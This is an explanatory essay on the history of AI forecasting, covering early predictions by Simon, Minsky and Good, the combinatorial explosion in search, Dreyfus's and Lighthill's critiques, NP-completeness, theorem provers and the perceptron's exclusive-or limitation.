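# Why optimistic AI predictions fail: technical barriers and underestimated delays

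## What an AI forecast claims, and the two ways it can fail

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as using language, proving theorems and recognising objects. In the 1950s and 1960s, several of its founders expected that within a few decades at most, machines would be able to do about the full range of human intellectual work, an ability now called human-level AI. This did not happen in that time. Forecasters have also predicted narrower achievements, from computer chess to self-driving cars, too early, and some recent forecasters have expected progress later than it came.

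A dated forecast contains two claims: that some approach can reach the target, and that it will progress toward the target at a certain rate. The target is the achievement being forecast. An approach is a family of methods, such as rules that programmers write by hand, or neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units that adjust their connections as they learn from examples.

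McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) made both claims in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the document that gave the field its name. They asked for support to bring ten researchers to Dartmouth College for two months in the summer of 1956. Their approach rested on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so exactly that a machine could simulate it. They also made a claim about pace, that a well-chosen group could make a "significant advance" in one summer on at least one of several problems, including language, forming concepts and self-improvement. They gave no date for human-level AI.

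People who argue about AI sometimes answer a claim about what an approach can achieve with a question about how long it will take. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, recounts an example from a 1961 panel discussion. Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth four, said he doubted that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it only had more memory, but he thought it was still possible. He also bet that it could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

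The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good was more careful than most to separate whether AI would arrive from when. Good (1959) guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. The guess was conditional on somebody building one within the next hundred years, which he considered only "odds on", meaning more likely than not.

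### Barrier and delay

A small model shows how each claim can fail. Suppose performance has a score P, the target is a score T, and the approach gains r points a year. The forecast is then the remaining distance divided by the rate:

years to target = (T − P) / r

If a system scores 40 today and gains 6 points a year, the formula gives ten years to reach a target of 100. The formula leaves out the ceiling, C, the best performance the approach can reach with any resources its users could realistically obtain. If the ceiling is below the target, there is a barrier, and more time and effort on the same approach will not reach the target.

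If the ceiling lies above the target, the forecast can still fail through delay. The forecaster may have underestimated the distance. If the target is actually at 160 on this scale, the remaining work is 120 points instead of 60. Or the forecaster may have overestimated the rate, expecting 6 points a year when the actual rate is 3. Either mistake alone would increase the time needed from ten years to twenty.

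In practice progress often slows as an approach nears its ceiling, and this makes the two failures hard to tell apart while they are happening. Let the yearly gain shrink in proportion to the distance left to the ceiling, so that

P(t) = C − (C − P₀)e^(−kt)

where P₀ is the starting score and k sets the speed. Take two approaches that both start at 40 and both gain 6 points a year at first. With a ceiling of 110, an approach reaches the target of 100 after about 23 years. With a ceiling of 80 it never does. After five years, though, the approach that will succeed stands at 64 and the one that will fail stands at 61, where a straight-line forecast had promised 70. Anyone watching sees two disappointing curves, three points apart. (Intelligence as a whole has no agreed scale like this one. Forecasters who extrapolate have to use a stand-in, such as a chess rating or a test score, and the stand-in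 can mislead them about the distance.)

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) allowed that machines might reach what he called a "ceiling". They might get no further than storing and retrieving huge amounts of information, translating, and writing music and poetry at great speed but without inspiration. He thought there was probably no such ceiling.

### How firm a barrier can be

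Whether a barrier is insurmountable depends on the approach and the resources behind it. One goal of the Dartmouth proposal was to make machines use language. Researchers who wrote rules of language by hand never produced a program that could hold an open-ended conversation. Researchers who trained neural networks on large amounts of text did, more than sixty years after the proposal. If hand-written rules could never have produced such a program, then that approach faced an insurmountable barrier, but the goal itself was only delayed.

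The firmest barrier is a mathematical proof that no method of a certain class can reach the target, though its importance depends on how wide the class is and what exactly the proof excludes. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives the example of Bruce Edmonds, who used the "no free lunch" theorems to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This does not rule out AI, because a program could still outperform every human in every situation a human will ever encounter, which is all that AI developers need.

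Cost is a less firm barrier, since the approach would work if somebody could pay for it. Good (1964), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, calculated that simulating all the neurons of a human brain, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, would cost about a hundred billion dollars. He thought this route too expensive, because he doubted that anyone would put up more than about £100 million. He still judged it more probable than not that somebody would build a machine far cleverer than any person before the year 2000, probably with the help of a very large artificial neural network. Whether an approach is affordable also depends on the budget and the decade. If the price of an artificial neuron fell to a tenth of a cent, the same simulation would cost ten million dollars.

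A barrier can also be an idea that nobody has had yet. Armstrong and his co-authors separate goals that people reach by "grind", which means applying known methods with more work and money, from goals that need "insight". Grind is fairly predictable; they note that project managers are often quite good at estimating how long a project will take, provided they are not directly involved in it. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved when they wrote, and they asked how anyone would predict the date of a solution. A missing idea is the least firm kind of barrier, since it can disappear in a day, but it is also the hardest to include in a forecast, because there is no rate for the model's formula to divide by.

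Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth four, addressed both of the weaker kinds in 1961. In remarks at the same panel, which Muehlhauser reprints, he accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate any machine, including the brain if the brain is one. But he added that the imitation usually runs far more slowly than the original, and that a programmer must be able to describe the thing being imitated in full detail, which nobody could do for the brain. Shannon thought the need for a description was the more important limit. The Dartmouth conjecture, which he had signed six years earlier, assumed that such a description was possible.

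### Why the Dartmouth authors were confident

McCarthy and his colleagues knew as much about computers as anyone alive, though their proposal looks naive in hindsight. According to the short biographies attached to it, Nathaniel Rochester was one of the two engineers responsible for the design of the IBM 701, a large computer then in wide use, and Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in networks of nerve cells. They also saw the obvious difficulties, noting that trying every possible answer in turn is inefficient and that nobody yet had a theory of how much calculation a problem requires. But they thought the main obstacle was a shortage of good programs, and that the speed and memory of the machines mattered less.

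Armstrong and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning that probably lay behind this. The four had a record of solving complicated problems by making simple models and improving them until something worked, and intelligence looked like one more such problem. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, so it was natural to suppose that parsing an English sentence, which any child manages, would be easier. Researchers learned only later that the tasks people find effortless are often the hardest to program, a pattern they now call Moravec's paradox. In terms of the model, the four misjudged the distance because they measured it by how hard the tasks are for people.

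An outsider in 1955 could still have objected that the early successes might have been the easy ones. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from machines of that size was assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for intelligence. Armstrong and his co-authors think that assumption was neither obviously wrong nor obviously right at the time, and that the proposal needed only more caveats about which parts might prove hard. That seems fair. The evidence available in 1955 supported trying, but it gave very little basis for predicting when the work would succeed.

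The summer was a poor test of the forecast. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled that the organisers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and got $7,500, that most participants came for short stays that only partly overlapped, and that "there was no real joint work". The forecast was for a group working together all summer, and no such group met. But in a 2006 remark cited by Muehlhauser, McCarthy said the main reason the workshop fell short of his hopes was that AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought.

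### What the early forecasters wrote

The best-known forecasts of the period come from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the text of an address that Simon gave at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957. In it, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. His most sweeping claim, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), was that machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. He set no ten-year limit for this, saying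 only that it would happen "in a visible future". He also warned that there were still very few successful programs of the relevant kind. Those he could list included a theorem prover, a program that learned to tell one letter from another and a fairly good checkers player.

The mathematician Richard Bellman thought the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor: Reply* (1958) addressed the three charges in turn. Simon never backed down. In an email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. All four had been due in 1967, so his verdict makes most sense if the predictions are judged on their direction and not their timing.

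Good kept revising his forecast. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970, according to Muehlhauser, he had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years, the wait he expected grew from 16 years to 24. Minsky, meanwhile, grew more confident. In 1961 he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime. In 1967 he wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

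Muehlhauser concludes that it is unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level AI when he wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", a line often quoted in accounts of early AI. It comes from an essay on whether machines would manage corporations, and the next sentence concerns the jobs people would keep. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in flexible problem-solving, in using their senses and hands, and in moving over rough ground. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, explains that comparative advantage depends on who is relatively better at a task, so a manager who types faster than the secretary may still do best to leave the typing to the secretary.

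The context is a weaker defence of Simon than that. Comparative advantage holds even when one party is better at everything, so the passage shows only that he did not expect people to run out of work. He still made the technical claim, which had proved wrong by 1980. Langlois judges that the economic forecasts in the same essay hold up remarkably well.

The second quotation is even weaker evidence. In 1970, an article by Brad Darrach in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Muehlhauser reports that Minsky denied saying this as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Another researcher who had spent time with Darrach complained of imaginary quotations and of demonstrations that never took place. The article also gives Alan Turing's first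 name as Ronald. Minsky's account of his views at the time, that AI might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, is not much better attested, since the earliest source Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981. It is safer to drop the *Life* quotation and keep the 1967 passage, which Minsky wrote himself and which is optimistic enough to serve as an example.

### AI winters

Researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" to warn each other. At a 1984 panel discussion, when companies were investing heavily in commercial AI programs, the moderator Drew McDermott said older colleagues worried that expectations had risen too high. He used the phrase for the collapse he hoped to prevent. Writers now use it for any period when funding and interest fall because AI has fallen short of forecasts.

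Accounts differ on when the first AI winter began. Some histories that Muehlhauser consulted put it near 1973, when the American defence research agency DARPA cut its spending on AI and a report by James Lighthill led the British government to end its support at all but two universities. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook dates the loss of optimism to 1966, when an official American report found no prospect of useful machine translation. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, remembered roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years. An AI winter is a decline in funding and enthusiasm, and funders can lose patience with a slow approach as easily as with one that is stuck. When they withdraw support from a slow approach, it loses researchers and computers, which delays it further.

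## Search problems that grow faster than computers

Simon's confidence in 1957 rested largely on a program called the Logic Theorist, which he and Newell had written with the programmer Cliff Shaw. It proved theorems in logic by searching for a sequence of steps connecting each theorem to statements it already had. Search was the main approach in early AI, and it worked well on small problems. But the number of possible sequences grew so quickly with the size of the problem that faster computers hardly helped with larger ones.

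### How the early programs searched

The Logic Theorist drew on *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived much of mathematics from logic. It usually worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. To prove a statement B, the program looked for a known statement of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. If A was an axiom or an earlier theorem, the proof was complete. Otherwise the program repeated the process on A. Several statements could usually serve as A, and each led to several more, so the possibilities formed a branching tree.

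To avoid following every branch, Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the program heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing where to search. One was to compare the overall form of two formulas and skip pairs that looked too different to match. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the program proved 38 of the 52 *Principia* theorems they tried it on. He adds that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in less than five minutes without heuristics. Wang could do this because the theorems came from a simple branch of logic that, unlike most of mathematics, has a mechanical procedure for breaking a formula into smaller pieces until it is clear whether the formula holds.

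In 1959 the same three men presented a more ambitious program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). It accepted any problem stated as a starting situation, a goal and a set of permitted moves. GPS compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them and looked for a move that would reduce it. If that move was not yet possible, making it possible became a new, smaller goal.

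One of the puzzles GPS solved involves three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. There are only 32 ways to distribute the six people and the boat between the two banks, and the rules forbid some of those, so a program that avoids returning to the same situation has very little to search. A program without that check might have to search up to 5^11, or about 49 million, sequences, because there are five possible boatloads and the shortest solution takes 11 crossings.

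### Why the possibilities multiply

Suppose there are b possible moves at every step. After one step there are b sequences, each of which can continue in b ways, so after two steps there are b × b. After d steps there are

b^d

sequences. With ten possible moves per step, a 20-step proof is one of 10^20 candidates. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. The table shows how long it would take to try every candidate on two machines, one of them a million times faster than the other.

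| Steps in the proof | Candidates | At a million per second | At a million million per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10^5 | 0.1 seconds | 0.0000001 seconds |
| 10 | 10^10 | 2.8 hours | 0.01 seconds |
| 15 | 10^15 | 32 years | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 10^20 | 3.2 million years | 3.2 years |
| 26 | 10^26 | 3.2 million million years | 3.2 million years |

If each step of a proof offers ten choices, a machine a million times faster can search only six steps further in the same time, reaching 26 steps instead of 20. In general, a machine s times faster reaches log s / log b further steps, where b is the number of choices at each step. If computers double in speed every two years, a tenfold improvement takes about 6.6 years and adds one step. Moving from ten-step proofs to 20-step proofs would take about 66 years.

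Reducing the number of moves the program considers helps far more. With two moves per step instead of ten, there are only about a million 20-step sequences. Dividing the problem also helps. If somebody supplies the right halfway statement, the program can replace one 20-step search with two ten-step searches, which together involve one five-billionth as many candidates. Mathematicians divide problems this way when they prove a lemma first.

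Heuristics reduce the number of moves a program must consider, but they can discard the right one. If a heuristic keeps the correct move 95 per cent of the time at each step, it preserves a whole 20-step solution about 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20) and a 100-step solution about 0.6 per cent of the time. Dreyfus made this objection to the chess programs of his day, whose heuristics either excluded some good moves or failed to prevent the combinatorial explosion.

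The problems that researchers used for demonstrations were too small to reveal this growth. A five-step search at a million candidates per second finishes in a tenth of a second, and a person watching cannot tell whether the program chose its moves well or had few to choose from. When Danny Hillis arrived at the AI laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a student in 1974, he found the field growing explosively. In a recollection that Muehlhauser quotes, Hillis says that a few years later "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", and the methods behind them did not seem to work on larger problems.

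### The first-step fallacy

Simon based his ten-year predictions on the programs that already existed and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", as quoted by Conversable Economist. In 1958 he, Newell and Shaw went further, writing that "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would be enough to provide the problem-solving power for an important new theorem. But if every extra step in a proof multiplies the work of finding it by ten, even a moderately longer proof takes enormously more work to find.

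*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) explains that the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy, the assumption that success on a simplified problem is the first step of a continuous path to the full one. Dreyfus gave the best-known illustration in 1965. Two AI researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon.

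He also cited a prediction whose deadline had already passed. Herbert Gelernter had written a program that proved theorems in school geometry. In 1960 he said hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but in 1963 they were not doing so.

Inferring eventual success from early progress is a fallacy, even if the conclusion turns out to be true. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) compares it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by continuing. Some early successes are real first steps, and chess programs that relied on search did eventually beat the world champion, thirty years after the date Simon predicted. A forecaster needs to know how running time grows with the size of the problem, which is often easy to measure. A researcher could have run a theorem prover on problems of four, five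 and six steps and noticed the running time increasing tenfold each time.

### What Dreyfus got right, and where he went too far

Dreyfus looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and in the first three he found early success followed by diminishing returns. He thought the explanation was that people avoid most of the search that programs carry out, because they first notice which part of a problem is worth attention and only then work through the alternatives one by one.

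Dreyfus took some of his evidence from Newell and Simon, who had compared the steps GPS took on a logic exercise with the remarks of a person thinking aloud while working on it. At one point the person went back and corrected an earlier step, and Newell and Simon conceded that GPS had no equivalent. They suggested giving the program a little hindsight about its past actions. Dreyfus answered that a program that rechecked all its past steps at every stage would be hopelessly slow, so the person must have had some very selective way of knowing what to check.

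He thought everyday problems were even worse, because nobody can list the moves in advance. Somebody betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but occasionally the result depends on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner. A program would never finish if it examined every such fact, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race.

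This was a good diagnosis of the programs he described. Newell had reached part of it independently. In a 1962 paper that Dreyfus quotes, Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs were at least partly unsolved. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), after the first burst of programs he turned increasingly to the limitations that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind, and he worked on these for the rest of his life.

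Dreyfus was wrong to extend his diagnosis from the programs to the computers. He wrote that "the boundary is near", and that significant progress on problems such as understanding language "must await computers of an entirely different sort". He argued that a digital computer can process only explicit, unambiguous pieces of information, while people tolerate ambiguity and take in a whole situation at once. But a digital computer can run a neural network, whose numbers are all explicit even though most mean nothing individually. Dreyfus quoted Shannon's suggestion that a machine for recognising patterns might need components that "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". This description fits neural networks fairly well, and the ones that later learned to use language ran on digital hardware.

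Dreyfus's own comparison with alchemy supports only a narrower conclusion about the approach. Alchemists failed to turn lead into gold because chemical methods cannot do it, but Dreyfus noted that physicists later did it by changing the atomic nucleus.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, published a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). In it he mocked a claim that a computer-controlled mechanical arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played the game. More seriously, he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. Papert was right that this reasoning was flawed, but he had a weaker answer to the observation that existing algorithms had stopped improving.

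Armstrong and his co-authors judge in *AI prediction case study 2* that Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons, but erred mainly by pushing his predictions to extremes. They think it was reasonable to find him implausible in 1965, since he was an outsider contradicting the experts, but that the experts should still have treated his analysis as a possibility and begun watching for the pattern he described. Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the early years and guesses, though not confidently, that he would have found it persuasive at the time.

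### The Lighthill report

The combinatorial explosion became an official argument against AI in Britain. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the Edinburgh group wanted it to buy an expensive American computer. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, for an independent opinion. He spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers. The council published his survey with comments by four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

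Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mostly of building robots and general problem solvers. He saw respectable if disappointing progress in the first two and very little in the third. As a mathematician, he singled out one general cause, the failure of researchers to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied. He wrote that in theorem proving, the explosion quickly cancelled out any advantage from faster computers.

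He accepted that programs with good heuristics performed better. But the heuristics contained human knowledge about one kind of problem, so he credited the intelligence to the people who wrote them. The best example was DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments. It succeeded because its developers had studied the chemistry in great detail, but this reliance on specialized knowledge also meant it could not solve other kinds of problems.

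Lighthill also discussed the most impressive demonstration of the time, a program by Terry Winograd that held typed conversations about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. He admired it but pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for slow conversation about a table-top. He argued that any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject would be "opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

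McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, answered that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually means a device for reducing it. He thought Lighthill had missed the field's main subject, which was how to represent information and solve problems, in machines or animals. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist whose comments appeared alongside the survey, similarly argued that the "bridge" was basic research with its own aims.

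McCarthy conceded, however, that some people had briefly been over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. He also criticised colleagues who invented general schemes for intelligent behaviour, such as GPS, and then published dates by which computers would reach certain levels of performance. They might have achieved these goals if they had been right about their schemes, but they were mistaken. According to Muehlhauser, McCarthy told a journalist in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

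McCarthy was right that researchers already knew about the combinatorial explosion, but in 1973 they still had no general solution to it. Lighthill reported that people who had studied the work generally believed that broad systems able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge would not appear in the twentieth century, and none did. He was less accurate when he treated the limits of existing programs as permanent. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

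Most of the field was more cautious than the correspondents Lighthill quoted, who expected machines to exceed human intelligence by 2000. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reproduces, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50.

According to the overview attached to the *Lighthill Report*, the report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in British AI among academics and at the council itself that lasted almost a decade, and the next attempt at a major programme began only in September 1982. In the United States, the combinatorial explosion played a smaller role. Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required DARPA to favour research with a military purpose, and Muehlhauser cites Nilsson's view that this also made basic AI research harder to fund.

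### What NP-completeness added

While Lighthill's correspondents argued about particular programs, theorists were learning how general the problem was. They studied NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. "Easy" here means that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n^3, and not like 2^n. For n = 100, n^3 is a million and 2^100 is about 10^30. Proof search belongs to NP if the question is whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length, because a computer can check a finished proof line by line. The logician Kurt Gödel had already written to John von Neumann in 1956 that a fast method for this question would let machines replace much of a mathematician's reasoning.

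In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Stephen Cook considered satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. With n variables there are 2^n choices. Cook showed that a computer can quickly translate any problem in NP into a satisfiability problem, so a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that 21 well-known problems, including ones about scheduling, packing and colouring maps, have the same property, now called NP-completeness.

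Before Karp's result, a researcher whose scheduling program slowed to a halt could suppose that a cleverer method would fix it. Karp showed that a fast scheduling method that always worked could also be used to solve the other 20 problems, and everything else in NP, quickly. Most theorists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. Theorists believe that every method for solving an NP-complete problem will be slow on some cases as they get larger, but these need not be the cases that anybody wants to solve. Engineers now routinely use satisfiability programs to check chip designs that involve millions of variables. Much of the improvement in these programs came from making them learn from dead ends. When a series of guesses leads to a contradiction, the program identifies which guesses caused it and never tries that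 combination again. If three guesses caused the contradiction, the new rule eliminates an eighth of the remaining possibilities.

The same programs can still fail on formulas with a few hundred variables that lack this kind of structure. Random formulas with three variables in each condition are hardest when there are about 4.3 conditions per variable, and much easier when there are far more or far fewer. Nobody has shown that mathematicians or schedulers can solve every large NP-complete problem quickly either, so a machine does not have to do so to match them.

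### The theorem forecast after 1967

By November 1967, ten years after Simon's address, no computer had produced an important new theorem. Some earlier claims had been exaggerated. Gelernter's geometry program had proved that the two base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and a reviewer, W. Ross Ashby, wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had failed to notice its proof. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around AD 300. A better candidate came in 1966, when mathematicians working interactively with a theorem prover called SAM noticed that one of its intermediate results settled an open question in lattice theory. The result was new, but it was a lemma in a specialised area.

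By then theorem provers had a more powerful method called resolution, which Alan Robinson introduced in 1965. It is a single rule that combines two statements into a third. If a theorem follows from a set of axioms, applying the rule repeatedly will eventually find a proof, but there is no limit on how long this will take. If a program starts with 100 statements and every pair produces a new one, it will have about 5,000 statements after one round, 13 million after two and 80 trillion after three. In practice most pairs produce nothing, but this only delays the explosive growth.

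In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough for any map. The result was important, but Appel and Haken had reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases for the computer to check. Around the same time, Douglas Lenat wrote a program called AM to attempt the other half of Simon's forecast, discovery. Guided by about 250 hand-written rules, AM rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, but it did not prove theorems.

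The strongest evidence for search without learning came in October 1996, when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture after running for about eight days. The conjecture, which dates from the 1930s, says that three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. The logician Alfred Tarski had worked on it without success. The problem was unusually well suited to search because it started from a handful of equations, had a fairly short proof, and was one about which people had little intuition. Earlier mathematicians had also shown that proving any one of several simpler statements would be enough. If the Robbins conjecture counts as important, Simon's forecast came true 29 years late.

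Most of mathematics offers no such conditions, and programs working there lacked a good way to choose the next step. Newell and Simon had expected people to write the heuristics, but from the late 2010s researchers instead trained neural networks on existing proofs to learn which steps tend to work in which situations. A separate program checked every step, so a bad suggestion wasted time but could not produce a false theorem. If the correct step is among the network's first two suggestions 99 per cent of the time, a 20-step search that tries only those two has about a million candidates instead of 10^20, and about an 82 per cent chance of including the proof.

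In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI used a language model in this way to prove 56 per cent of a set of theorems held out of its training. The best earlier system had proved 21 per cent. The problem is harder in geometry, because many proofs need an extra point or line and there are infinitely many to choose from. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which combined a language model to suggest these additions with a conventional program to work out what followed from them, solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. Its successor and another DeepMind system, AlphaProof, together scored 28 out of 42 on that summer's Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal.

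A program that checks proofs also makes it possible to train without human examples. AlphaProof attempted many problems, learned from the proofs that passed the check, and got better at judging which steps were promising. But Olympiad problems have known answers, and Simon had predicted an important new theorem. By November 2026, 59 years after his deadline, a language model had met that standard by helping a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. The community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

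## A proved limit that was read too broadly: perceptrons and neural networks

In July 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a program that simulated a simple neural network, which he called the perceptron. The program learned from examples instead of searching with hand-written rules. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons could not perform some simple-looking tasks. Their proofs covered only networks with a single layer of adjustable connections, but many researchers concluded that neural networks in general were a dead end.

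### How the perceptron learned

Rosenblatt's group built a physical perceptron, the Mark 1, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. It had a square "retina" of 400 light sensors. Fixed, mostly random wiring connected the sensors to 512 association units, each of which fired if it received enough signal from its sensors. Adjustable connections linked these units to eight response units, which gave the machine's answer. Olazaran (1991) reports in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that a small motor set the strength of each adjustable connection and that the machine filled a room.

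A response unit adds up the signals it receives and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Let vᵢ be the signal from association unit i (1 if it fires, 0 if not), wᵢ the strength or "weight" of the connection, and θ the threshold. The output o is then

o = 1 if w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ θ, and o = 0 otherwise

To train the machine, an operator shows it a pattern and compares its output with the correct answer, t. Each weight then changes by

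Δwᵢ = η(t − o)vᵢ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. If the answer was right, t − o is zero and nothing changes. If the unit should have fired and didn't, every connection that carried a signal gets stronger, and if it fired wrongly, those connections get weaker.

Suppose a unit with two inputs should fire only when both are on. Its threshold is 1 and both weights are 0.4, so when both inputs are on, the total is only 0.8 and the unit doesn't fire. With a learning rate of η = 0.2, one correction raises both weights to 0.6. Both inputs together now give 1.2 and either one alone gives 0.6, so the unit fires only when both are on.

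In 1960 Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights gives the right answer for every training pattern, the perceptron learning rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. The theorem caused considerable excitement, but it does not show which tasks have such weights.

### The claims of 1958

Rosenblatt (1958) introduced the perceptron in his laboratory's magazine as a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings without any human training, and expected a working model within a year. He wrote that a perceptron could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands, and that translating speech from one language into another was one stage further off. He also imagined perceptrons that landed aircraft, wrote abstracts for libraries and described other planets from a spacecraft.

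He was more careful about dates. He expected no practical applications in the immediate future, and the cost of an association unit would first have to fall to a few hundredths of what it was. The next stage might take "two years or ten years".

Newspapers mostly left this out. The Office of Naval Research, which paid for the project, presented it to the press in Washington, and the *New York Times* then reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt later complained that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But reporters had not invented all of it. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes Rosenblatt as saying that it would be possible to build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line.

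The demonstration was much more modest. An IBM 704 simulating a perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view, and got 97 out of 100 right. Olazaran explains that this task suited the machine unusually well, because a perceptron grouped images by how much they overlapped in its field of view. Two squares on the left overlap a good deal, but neither overlaps a square on the right. The same perceptron could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size that appeared at random on either side. Before the machine could recognise faces, researchers had to find a way for it to recognise a shape wherever it appeared.

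Rosenblatt knew this, and in his 1962 book he listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train networks with more layers. He was most pessimistic about separating a figure from its background and recognising spatial relations, such as one object being inside another.

### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is on. For a single threshold unit to compute it, the weights and threshold must satisfy four conditions:

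- Both inputs off, so the unit must stay silent: 0 < θ
- Only the first input on, so it must fire: w₁ ≥ θ
- Only the second input on, so it must fire: w₂ ≥ θ
- Both inputs on, so it must stay silent: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ. But the last condition requires w₁ + w₂ to be less than θ, so no such weights exist and training cannot find them.

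A single unit cannot compute most functions of more than a few on-off inputs. It can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four, and about one in 45,000 of the functions of five.

A network can compute exclusive-or with one extra unit. Both inputs connect to the output unit with a weight of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. The extra "hidden" unit sits between the inputs and the output, fires only when both inputs are on, and connects to the output with a weight of −2. A single active input gives the output unit a total of 1, so it fires. Two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it doesn't.

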